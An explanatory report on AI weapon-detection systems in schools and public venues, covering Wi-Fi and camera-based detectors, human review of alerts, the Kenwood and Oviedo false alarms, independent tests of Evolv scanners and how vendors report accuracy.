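Wi-Fi signals pass through cloth and plastic but bounce off metal, and a human body absorbs and scatters them. A receiver can record how the signals have weakened and scattered, a measurement called channel state information. MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* (2024) reports that early systems could locate a person only to within two metres, and that AI has since helped researchers extract much more information from the same signals. CurvePoint's software learns from many examples which signal changes are associated with a gun, according to StateScoop's *New gun-detection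 system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*.

Common Wi-Fi signals have wavelengths of roughly 6 or 12 centimetres, far shorter than the waves in a walk-through scanner but still long compared with details of a pistol such as the trigger guard. A sensor can't clearly resolve features much smaller than the wavelength, so it relies on a blurred pattern of reflections, which also changes whenever students crowd together or turn their bags.

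Hempfield Area High School in western Pennsylvania installed the sensors at five doorways in December 2025. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told Reese that the system had reached 95% accuracy with a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests. He acknowledged that a real school might contain weapons and hiding methods the software hadn't learned to recognize. StateScoop reported that nobody had independently audited the system, and quoted Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who doubted the figures and called for an outside test.

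Meeting the 4% target would still have meant about 40 false alarms each morning for every 1,000 students. Staff would also have had to find each flagged student inside the building, whereas a guard at a gate can stop the person on the spot.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that the school had switched off its Wi-AI system after many false positives. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. Neither he nor the company gave the actual figure.

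Smith replied that Hempfield had been a site for testing and evaluation, never an operational deployment. He blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and said the company was not currently supporting operational deployments anywhere. His description of Hempfield is largely fair, because Reese's December 2025 article already described a pilot in which districts would commit to a contract only if the system met agreed standards. But when CurvePoint announced a contract with the Montoursville district in early 2026, it used the word "deployments" for its work in Pennsylvania schools, so parents could easily have believed that the system was further along.

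The trial served its purpose, since Hempfield found the problem before relying on the sensors, and the district will get its money back. Holtzman said the district was open to testing the technology again.

Hempfield is keeping its OpenGate walk-through detectors for now, and in September 2026 it announced plans to add them at all five elementary schools for $121,000, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). When the high school first tried the detectors in 2024, the district asked students to take laptops out of their bags and bring plastic water bottles instead of metal ones, according to WHJB's *Hempfield School District to Test New Weapons Detection System at High School* (2024).

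## Does human review stop a false alarm before police arrive?

A guard who gets an alert at a walk-through scanner can open the student's bag, but a person checking a camera alert has only pictures and may be in another state. Schools rely on these checks to keep the software's mistakes from reaching the police. Here, a false alarm means a lockdown or police response where there was no threat, so a mistaken alert that a reviewer dismisses doesn't count.

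### Who checks an alert

Baltimore County has two checks. After Omnilert's monitoring staff forward an image, trained staff in the school district's safety department validate or cancel the alert and call the police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

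At ZeroEyes, the analyst's decision can be the last check before the police set out, as it seems to have been in the Florida clarinet case.

An analyst's mistake is therefore more serious at ZeroEyes than at Omnilert. A ZeroEyes analyst who forwards a doubtful image may be sending armed officers into a school, whereas Omnilert's analysts know that the district's staff will look at the image again.

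A second check helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer mistakes 5% of harmless images for threats, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 harmless image in 400 would get past both. But the analyst and the school see much the same picture, so an image that fools the analyst is more likely than most to fool the school. School staff may, however, know things the picture doesn't show, such as that football practice has just ended.

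### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a ride home with three teammates and eating Doritos their coach had handed out. The table combines the district's timeline, the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education, and the company's account.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's analysts forward an image of Allen, and 15 people receive the notification: 5 from the school system and 10 from the county police. |
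| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and the police department's Maryland Safe Schools facilitator review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

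In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) reports that the students' lawsuit alleges at least six police cars then pulled up and eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said after the searches found no weapons. By then Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket, according to The Banner.

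Three people in the district's review rejected the image within two minutes, but police came anyway because the principal had seen the alert and not the cancellation. The inspector general's investigators traced this partly to the way the messages appeared on a phone. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The Banner reported that the principal noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

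The principal had also contacted the wrong person. The district expects administrators worried about an alert to contact its central security staff, who would have known about the cancellation. But this rule can't have been very clear, because the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol and corrected this later in the week.

The available records don't show whether the principal had been trained to handle the alert correctly. Staff told the inspector general's office that principals, assistant principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the office couldn't verify this without attendance logs, which nobody provided. It found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training, although staff could take an internal course online. According to Matthews, investigators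 also found that weaknesses in school procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as possible active threats.

The inspector general's office recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and the county police on its alert procedures twice a year

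The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

Charles County, Maryland, which also installed Omnilert in 2023, already sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. When the software flags a student, his team can usually send the principal a picture, ask who the student is and call the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger. Stoddard also said his district had had no false positives. Since he mentions toy weapons, he presumably doesn't count alerts about them as false positives.

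### What the 1% figure shows

Going by the inspector general's figures, reviewers seem to stop nearly all of the software's mistakes. Omnilert's staff dismissed 96% of flagged objects, and fewer than 1% of the rest required a call to the police, so fewer than 1 flagged object in 2,500 led to a call. If 5,000 alerts passed review in two years, as guessed earlier, the police received fewer than 50 calls from 165 schools, or at most about one every two weeks. Without review, they would have received about 171 a day.

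The 1% figure doesn't show how many of the calls to the police involved a real gun, so it can't be used to calculate the precision of the alerts that reached them. Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figure doesn't support the allegation in the students' lawsuit that the other 99% were mistakes. It may also exclude the Kenwood alert, because the district cancelled that alert within two minutes and it could hardly have "required" a call to the police.

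The figure also doesn't show whether reviewers dismissed any real guns. A dismissed image usually gets no further attention, and if the person leaves without firing, nobody learns that the gun was there. Research on visual search gives some reason for concern. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools among pictures of other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Real guns are probably rarer than that among the images that Omnilert's analysts check, but the analysts' task is easier in one respect because the software has already marked where to look.

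Within weeks of the Kenwood case, Baltimore County had another false alarm. On a Friday in November 2025, the AI system reported a possible gun at Parkville High School. Students were relocated and police responded but found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). The failure at Kenwood was one of communication, but if staff at Parkville followed the district's procedure, the safety department validated the alert and so misjudged the image. Clearer cancellation messages wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because there would be no cancellation to send.

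### The clarinet alert in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student in the hallway of Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. An analyst passed the image on, the school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. They were looking for a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon".

An officer searched classrooms but found nobody of that description and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the boy with his clarinet. The boy said he was dressed as a character from the Christmas film *Red One* and hadn't realized how he was holding the instrument. The police took no further action.

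The Washington Post describes the closer review as a second look at the image that ZeroEyes had flagged, while WKMG News 6 describes it as a further review of the school's security cameras. If the reviewer looked at the same image again, the analyst had overlooked signs that the object was a clarinet. If the reviewer used other footage, the analyst may have judged the image reasonably but lacked a second view of the student. Either way, a person with access to the images found the mistake while the police were still searching, so a slightly longer check might have prevented the lockdown.

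ZeroEyes defends its analyst's decision to forward the image. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the student appeared to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled a shooter. The company hires reviewers with military or police experience, whom Alaimo described as calm under pressure and very good at identifying guns. He said that superintendents, police chiefs and security directors ask to be alerted "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent agreed that the system had worked as intended.

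This is a coherent policy, and some schools may well want it. But under it, analysts remove images that are clearly harmless and pass on the doubtful ones without confirming that the object is a gun, so schools and police should expect some lockdowns over objects like the clarinet. In 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, also locked down after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person carrying a rifle.

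### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

Alaimo's "fraction of a doubt" follows from treating a missed gun as far worse than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an image shows a real gun, *M* the harm done by dismissing a real gun and *F* the harm done by forwarding a harmless object. Dismissing the image does an average harm of *p* × *M*, and forwarding it does an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Forwarding is therefore the better choice whenever

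*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should forward any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a gun, so an analyst who was 99% sure that the object was a clarinet should still have sent the image. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 5%, and the same analyst should have dismissed it.

*F* is much larger if armed officers respond to the alert, because there is a small chance that they shoot someone. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains schools, told The Washington Post that false reports can create dangerous situations when armed police come looking for a shooter. She also warned of "alarm fatigue", in which people who have seen many false alerts stop taking alerts seriously. That would make the next real alert less effective, which adds to the harm of a false alarm.

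People do respond this way when one kind of mistake has worse consequences than the other. David Green and John Swets described the effect in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), a standard text on how people detect faint signals. Listeners report hearing a faint tone more readily when the experimenter rewards them well for real tones and penalizes them little for imagined ones. They need less evidence to say yes, though their hearing is no better.

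Vendors have had similar incentives. After a school shooting, people will ask why the system missed the gun, whereas most false alarms end with an apology. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert because its software didn't detect the gunman's pistol. Now that the Kenwood students have sued the company too, it has a financial reason to avoid both missed guns and false alarms.

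### Seconds to decide, and a picture to decide from

ZeroEyes says its system can alert police within seconds of a weapon appearing. Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, wrote that the Kenwood image "was verified and forwarded" to the district within seconds because it closely resembled a gun being held. Three members of the district's staff then took up to two minutes to reject it.

Keith Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001) shows how time pressure can affect such judgments. Payne briefly showed people a Black or a white face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked which object it was. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. Without the deadline, the faces affected how quickly they answered but had little effect on their accuracy. Analysts have longer than half a second, so the effect on them may be smaller.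 But the inspector general's conclusion that Omnilert showed no bias, which Allen's family disputes, is based on how the software works, not on a test of the people who check its alerts.

A longer review also delays the response to a real threat. Police reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal reported the alert. If the school had waited for a two-minute review before calling, a real gunman would have had eight minutes before police arrived.

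Extra time helps only if the picture contains enough information. The enlarged images in Omnilert's alerts add no detail and can cut out the surroundings. In the Kenwood case, these were four teenagers eating chips at a picnic table. People can also disagree about the same image. Mitchell said the Kenwood image still looks like a gun to most people, even those who know it isn't one. Police showed it to Allen, who told The Banner it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

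### Deferring to the machine

Chad Marlow, of the American Civil Liberties Union, blames mistakes like the one in Florida on reviewers deferring to the software. He told The Washington Post that a reviewer who sees that the software has flagged a gun, and knows that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling it a weapon.

Studies of people who check a computer's suggestions support part of this argument. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect, which counts in favour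 of ZeroEyes' hiring policy, but didn't remove it. Grading an X-ray is a finer judgment than recognizing a gun, so the effect on gun reviewers could be smaller.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes than those who trusted it. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who had to correct any error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, apparently because rejecting them took more work. For gun detection, this suggests that dismissing an alert should take no more effort than forwarding it. An analyst who has to justify every dismissal in writing would probably forward more false alarms.

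Still, Omnilert's analysts can't be deferring to the software very often, since they reject 24 of every 25 objects it flags. Anyone who does that all day soon learns that the software is usually wrong. Deference is more likely among people who see few alerts and know that someone has already checked them. Mitchell's word "verified" meant that an analyst thought the image looked like a gun, but a principal or police officer could easily take it to mean that there was a gun. Kylee Ciullo, the Florida parent who defended the clarinet alert, reasoned this way when she told WKMG News 6 that the event must have been serious because "a professional thought the school should go into lockdown".

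### From the reviewer to the officer

Doubts can also disappear as people pass an alert along. Omnilert's analysts had seen "what appeared to be a firearm". By the time the first officer reached Kenwood, the call was about a suspicious person with a weapon. The students allege that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original footage, according to Matthews. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert.

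The Florida police received a more careful description. Their report refers to a "suspected weapon", and dispatchers passed on information about a band instrument while the officer was still searching. The officer then questioned the student about his costume and clarinet. Sending police before the review is complete can therefore work, but only if a correction reaches the officers before they reach the student. At Kenwood no correction reached the officers in time, although a representative of their own department had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

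## What have independent tests of weapon detectors found?

Human review can stop a false alert but can't catch a gun the detector missed, so a school choosing a detector needs to know both its detection rate and its false positive rate at the setting the school will use. Public tests of the best-known products give at most one of these rates. Here, a false alarm is an alert after which staff found no weapon, whatever they did next.

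### A Bronx hospital in 2022

New York City's public hospital system tried Evolv's walk-through scanners for seven months at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) reports the results, which the local news site obtained through a public records request. About 194,000 people passed through the scanners, which raised an alarm for roughly one in four.

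The records divide about 51,100 alarms into three groups. About 43,800 were false. Of the rest, 7,027 (96%) came from law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons. The last 295 came from other people, on whom staff found 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 items labelled "other", which probably include bats.

In September, the last month, 27,900 visitors set off nearly 7,000 alarms and the hospital recorded 345 "potential threats". Most of those 345 must have been officers too, since Hell Gate puts the rest at 0.45% of that month's alarms, or about 31 people. In all seven months, staff found weapons on only 295 people who weren't officers.

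Excluding the officers, staff found one gun for about every 1,800 alarms. They handled about 205 false alarms a day. A hospital with guards at its doors can probably manage that, and few hospitals would want those 24 guns inside. Mayor Eric Adams, who wanted the scanners in the subway, said hospitals and companies had told him the technology was "living up to our expectation".

Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the scanners, called the finds "essentially a coincidence" of searching so many people. The records aren't enough to tell whether he is right. Searching a random quarter of visitors would turn up about a quarter of the weapons. To find out whether the scanners did better than that, the hospital would have had to search some of the people who didn't set off the alarm and see how many weapons it had missed. Counting every armed officer who walked through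 would have been a partial check, because the share who set off the alarm would be the detection rate for service pistols.

### The New York subway in 2024

The police later tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. The scanners averaged fewer than five scans per station per day, while the hospital scanned about 930 people a day in September.

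The police released these figures in a four-sentence statement two months after the pilot ended, and only after City & State (2024) asked for them several times and wrote about the delay. According to ABC News, the statement omitted the number of officers needed, the length of each screening and the number of riders who refused. The police also declined to release the results of a 2022 trial at City Hall, telling Hell Gate that the data would reveal "non-routine techniques and procedures".

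The test would probably have found no guns even if riders carried them as often as the hospital's visitors did. Hospital staff found one gun on a member of the public for every 8,100 people scanned, and at that rate 2,749 scans would find none about seven times out of ten.

### Why one pilot has a rate of 95% and the other 4.29%

According to Hell Gate, 95% of the hospital's alarms in September were false. The police gave the subway's false positive rate as 4.29%, but that is a share of people scanned, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The table gives both measures for each pilot.

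| | Hospital, seven months | Hospital, September only | Subway |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 194,000 | 27,900 | 2,749 |
| Alarms | about 51,100 | about 7,000 | 130 |
| Alarms with a weapon, including officers' | 7,322 | 345 | 12 |
| False alarms | about 43,800 | about 6,650 | 118 |
| False alarms as a share of alarms | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| False alarms as a share of people scanned | 23% | 24% | 4.3% |

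The subway column assumes that each knife set off one alarm. A commentary from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, made the same assumption and described the subway's false positive rate as 90%. Another source gave a rate of 4.29% for the same pilot, and both did the arithmetic correctly.

Without the alarms set off by officers' pistols, more than 99% of the hospital's alarms would have been false. The hospital's scanner produced about five times as many false alarms per person scanned, which is the better measure for comparing the scanners.

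A difference in sensitivity settings could explain all of that gap. At the school whose alert rates Evolv published, moving up one sensitivity level, from D to E, raised the alert rate from 5% to an estimated 27%. Nobody has published the setting used in either pilot. But police found one knife per 229 scans in the subway, six times the hospital's rate, and a less sensitive scanner should find fewer. Riders may carry more knives than hospital visitors do, or the police may have counted pocket tools that the hospital ignored.

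The choice of rate also affects predictions. Schwarz used the hospital's alarm rate to predict a million false alerts a day among four million subway riders. The subway's own rate gives about 172,000, still far too many for the police to check. Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, had told investors before the pilot that subways were not "a good use-case for us".

### Watching the gates at six New York venues

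IPVM and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, watched Evolv scanners at three museums, a performing arts venue, a stadium and a bowling alley. According to S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* (March 2025), the scanners falsely flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54% on rainy days, when more people carry umbrellas.

S.T.O.P. campaigns against surveillance technology, but its figure is close to the figure in the hospital's own records. Its claim that none of the flagged visitors had a weapon is less certain, because the observers relied on the guards' checks and reported that guards often ignored alarms or gave visitors only a quick look. A few missed weapons would barely change the false alarm rate, but the guards' behaviour is a serious finding, because a scanner can't keep out a gun if guards let the person carrying it through.

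Nikita Ermolaev, an IPVM engineer, said in S.T.O.P.'s press release that venues have to compromise security to give visitors the easy entry that Evolv promised. He added that Evolv's new chief executive had said the company aimed to improve performance. Evolv did not comment for the study.

### The university test of Evolv

Most people scanned in the pilots were unarmed. To measure detection, testers have to carry weapons through the scanner. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran such a test of Evolv Express in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. In these tests, which NCS4 calls operational exercises, security practitioners watch a product at a real event and rate it from 0 to 3 on a list of criteria.

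NCS4's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the scanner detected many types of guns every time. A longer private version of the report, which IPVM obtained through a freedom of information request, included less flattering results. The scanner detected 92% of micro-compact pistols, which make up about a quarter of 9mm handgun sales, according to IPVM. It detected 53% of knives, and none of some kinds, although the testers used one of its highest sensitivity settings. The evaluators scored it 1.3 out of 3 for knives and recommended "full transparency" with potential customers.

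BBC News reports that the scanner missed large knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs (42%). The detection rate was therefore 58%, higher than IPVM's 53%, presumably because IPVM's figure covers a wider range of knives. With only 24 walkthroughs, the true rate for the same mix of knives could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%. An average across knife types also means little when the scanner never detects some of them, because the result depends on which knives the testers brought.

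Averaging hid the problem in the public score. NCS4 combined eight tests of metal weapons into one category, which scored 2.7. A scanner that scored zero on knives and 3 on the other seven tests would still have averaged 2.6. In the overall score, that category had no more weight than a test of whether a tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection.

The main weakness of NCS4's testing for false alarms is that it included small harmless objects but not laptops, metal tumblers or umbrellas. An early draft warned that such items "will produce false alerts", and Evolv vice-president Richard Abraham changed "will" to "may". The omission also makes the results for guns harder to interpret. A gate that stopped everyone would catch every gun, so a 100% detection rate at a high setting is impressive only if the false positive rate at that setting is acceptable.

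### The dispute over the university's report

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents. A draft agreement names Evolv as the "sponsor" of the test for a fixed price, about $20,000 according to two people familiar with the costs. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The public report on the test mentioned no payment, and Evolv described NCS4 as "fully independent".

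Evolv drafted the criteria for NCS4's test of its detector and delivered the final version the day before testing. The criteria set no minimum detection rate for knives, though NCS4 usually set one for the objects it tested. After seeing the results, Evolv staff went through at least 14 drafts of the report and deleted the knife score and the evaluators' comments about knives. The public version was less than half as long as NCS4's first draft.

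Stacey Hall, NCS4's executive director, replied that the centre had used tracked changes only to collect Evolv's feedback and had kept control of the report. She said NCS4 had not edited any ratings and that the evaluators approved every change to their comments. Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, said the company had never asked for changes to the scores.

The documents contradict part of Loof's statement. Evolv told NCS4 that several scores were "a bit low", and Loof asked whether the centre could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score. It did replace a 2.0 for another feature with "N/A", explaining that the evaluators had not observed the feature well enough. Its first draft, however, had included ratings from all three of them. IPVM's evidence therefore shows that Evolv removed bad results from public view, but not that anyone raised a score.

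Evolv says that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers "a blueprint", and that customers can read the private report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. This is a reasonable argument for not naming the knives that got through, which BBC News didn't name either, but a weaker one for withholding the overall detection rate. That rate would help schools decide whether to buy the scanner without showing attackers which knives it misses.

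Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It had presented the report to investors as validation of its technology, but Hall said that the centre's exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities".

### A school district tests its cameras

Independent tests of gun-detection cameras are rarer. On 31 August 2022, the Escondido school district in California had officers carry a rifle and handguns past cameras connected to Omnilert's software. The district's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022) lists the results for each camera.

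| Camera | Result |
|---|---|
| School parking lot, camera 1 | No detections, though an officer held up a gun well within the advertised range |
| School parking lot, camera 2 | Two detections, both after daylight improved, though an officer walked around with a rifle for some time |
| School lobby | Several detections, but none as the officers came in by the public entrance |
| District office entrance | Three detections, which arrived slowly |
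| District office lobby | Seven detections, when the tester expected many more |
| Entry-gate unit under trial | A detection from a low-resolution camera |

The tester thought one miss was understandable because the officer with the rifle stood where the first camera recorded only about 20 pixels per foot. A seven-inch pistol at that distance would be about 12 pixels long. The tester also wondered whether a box the camera drew around moving objects had interfered with the software.

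These results are better than they look, because a school needs only one early alert about a gunman, and five of the six cameras gave at least one. But the district didn't count how many times an officer showed a weapon to each camera, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. It also didn't test harmless objects such as a phone, an umbrella or a bag of chips, so the results don't show how often the software raises false alarms. The test is also four years old, so it may no longer reflect how well Omnilert's software works.

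University researchers publish more precise figures for their own detectors, but these don't show how often the detectors flag harmless images either. The test by Dumitru and Spînu included only 444 images without a weapon. If each of the remaining images showed one weapon, the reported precision and detection rate imply about 95 wrong detections. The detector would have flagged about one in five of the harmless images if all these errors were in them, and none if all the errors were in images that also showed a weapon. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

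### Tests with secret results

Evolv lists more recent evaluations of its scanners by the TSA, by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025 and by the National Safe Skies Alliance, which tests airport security equipment, in 2024. Evolv also paid a British company, Metrix NDT, for a test in 2024. Only authorized bodies can obtain the Homeland Security and Safe Skies reports, and customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the Metrix report.

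Much testing of weapon detectors happens out of public view. National Safe Skies Alliance's *Report List* (2025) shows that in 2024 the organization tested Evolv Express at Fort Lauderdale's airport, Xtract One's scanner in Oakland and Athena Security's in San Diego, all for screening airport workers, but it gives only the reports' titles, not their results. Even the full reports might be of limited use to schools, where, unlike at airport worker checkpoints, hundreds of people carrying Chromebooks can arrive within 20 minutes.

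Buyers who can't read a test have to rely on the vendor's account of it. In February 2024, Evolv announced that a British government security agency was among the testers that had found its scanner highly effective. Evolv changed the wording after the BBC found that the agency does no such testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Evolv then said that Metrix had "tested and validated" the scanner to the agency's standards. Metrix said it had run tests but had not validated anything, because judging the results was outside its remit.

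Vendors also cite the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits companies' liability if their security products fail in a terrorist attack. SourceSecurity reports that ZeroEyes holds the law's full designation, which the company says the government grants only to thoroughly tested technologies. The designation is some evidence that officials have examined the product, but it doesn't come with a public detection rate or false positive rate.

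IPVM, which tests security equipment, hasn't been able to test Evolv's scanners. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, IPVM explained that it normally buys products on the open market, but the scanners were available only from Evolv, which refused to let IPVM test them.

### Standards written for metal detectors

A common standard would let buyers compare products without relying on each vendor's choice of test. The US government has had one for walk-through metal detectors for decades. *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (2003), from the Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, sets out the performance requirements and test methods. Its test objects include guns and knives made of aluminium and zinc, which aren't magnetic. An evaluator in the NCS4 exercise wrote that Evolv's scanner could not detect such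 metals at all, and IPVM found the same in informal tests at a venue. Evolv had the evaluator's comment removed. Ignoring non-magnetic metals could prevent some false alarms over drinks cans, but the scanner would also miss a lead pipe bomb.

The newest standard, from the international standards organization ASTM (2022), sets minimum performance for any walk-through detector that looks for hidden metal. Its keywords include "innocuous test objects" and "discrimination", which suggests that it also covers how well a detector ignores harmless things. Testers use stand-ins instead of real weapons, which makes results easier to repeat and is a fair test of a detector that responds to any large piece of metal. But software trained to recognize the signatures of real guns might ignore a stand-in, or react to it for the wrong reason. Evolv's advice to buyers, *Key Considerations for Testing Weapons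 Detection Systems*, recommends testing with real firearms and knives.

Neither standard covers software that looks for guns in video. ASTM's *Subcommittee F12.60 on Controlled Access Security, Search, and Screening Equipment* page lists standards for metal detectors and X-ray machines but none for gun-detection cameras or AI weapon detection in general. Evolv, which tests its scanners against ASTM's standards, also says no universal standard for weapons detection exists.

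Even ordinary metal detectors are hard to test well. *Development of test methods*, by Nicholas Paulter of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, argues that existing standard methods don't measure detection performance rigorously or reproducibly, and that testing every case would cost too much. NIST researchers found that a person's size, speed and path through the gate can all change the alarm signal. They concluded that a robot could check whether a detector meets a baseline by carrying six objects along one path at a constant speed. This test would not measure how well the detector works on a crowd of teenagers carrying full school bags.

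### What nobody has measured in public

No public test has run both hidden weapons and ordinary school bags through the same scanner at the same setting and counted the misses and false alarms, or shown how each changes as staff raise the sensitivity. For cameras, no public test has reported both how many harmless objects are flagged per hour of school video, before human review, and what share of real guns is detected in the same building. The Hempfield trial of Wi-Fi sensors could have supplied some of these numbers, but neither the school nor the company published them.

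False alarms are easier to measure than missed weapons, because about a thousand people enter a large high school without a weapon every morning. A scanner that catches a pistol in 24 walkthroughs out of 24 could still be missing as many as 12% of them. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, testers would need about 300 walkthroughs without a miss for one weapon at one setting, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. Testing three weapons at all seven of Evolv's settings would take about 17 hours, and longer if the testers also varied where they hid the weapon and what else was in the bag.

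## How do vendors measure and report accuracy?

Vendors publish many numbers about their detectors, but seldom the ones a buyer needs to calculate precision, detection rate or false positive rate. Here, a false alarm is an alert that reaches a customer when there was no threat, so alerts that the vendor's own reviewers dismissed don't count.

### Seven trillion frames and 160 apprehensions

ZeroEyes (2026) reports that its software analysed more than 7 trillion video frames between January and October 2026. In that time the company sent customers 4,659 notifications, and police or security guards made at least 160 apprehensions after these notifications.

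The frame count works out at one notification per 1.5 billion frames, which makes the system look almost flawless. But most frames probably show empty corridors or people who plainly aren't holding a weapon. ZeroEyes could double the frame count by analysing twice as many frames per second from the same cameras, and its customers would get no fewer false alarms.

About 3.4% of the notifications ended in an apprehension, but the other 96.6% were not necessarily false alarms. ZeroEyes counts an apprehension only if police or guards found the person and physically stopped or detained them, and if the client, a responder or reliable follow-up confirmed this. The count therefore excludes real threats such as someone who waves a pistol in a car park and drives off before police arrive, or a gunman whose arrest nobody reported to the company. Some notifications were about knives or intruders, which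 the system also looks for, and many intruders presumably leave when challenged.

An apprehension isn't always a correct alert either, because the definition doesn't require an arrest, a charge or a weapon. If ZeroEyes had been running the cameras at Kenwood High School, the handcuffing of Taki Allen over a bag of chips would have counted as an apprehension. So the true precision could be higher or lower than 3.4%.

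To determine its precision, ZeroEyes would have to divide the 4,659 notifications into confirmed threats, confirmed false alarms and unresolved cases. If there were 1,000 confirmed threats, 500 false alarms and 3,159 unresolved cases, precision would be 67% among the resolved cases, but it could be anywhere from 21% to 89% among all notifications. The company could estimate precision to within about 6 percentage points without investigating every case, by establishing what happened in 300 cases picked at random. It should also report guns, knives and intruders separately, because high precision for intruders could hide low precision for guns.

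### Counting only successes

In a review of its 2025 results, ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023. The number is good evidence that the system finds real guns, but it doesn't count false alarms or guns the cameras missed.

The meaning of "confirmed" is also unclear. In its guide to gun detection, ZeroEyes mentions "over 1,000 real-world dispatches", and a spokesperson told The Washington Post that the product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. If both figures count the same events, the company treats every dispatch as a confirmed gun, and "confirmed" means only that an analyst approved the image. If they are separate counts, the difference between them would roughly indicate the number of false alarms, but the company hasn't published it.

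ZeroEyes is more careful about what its successes achieved, writing beside the 2026 figures, "We do not claim these outcomes mean a shooting was prevented." This is right, since nobody can know what most of the people apprehended would have done. Omnilert has been bolder, according to a lawsuit by Antonyous Henin, who survived the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. jmason.ie's *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm* (2026), a blog post quoting Ars Technica, reports that the suit alleges Omnilert said gun detection "could have mitigated or prevented tragedy" at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida, where a gunman killed 17 people in 2018.

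### Claims with no number at all

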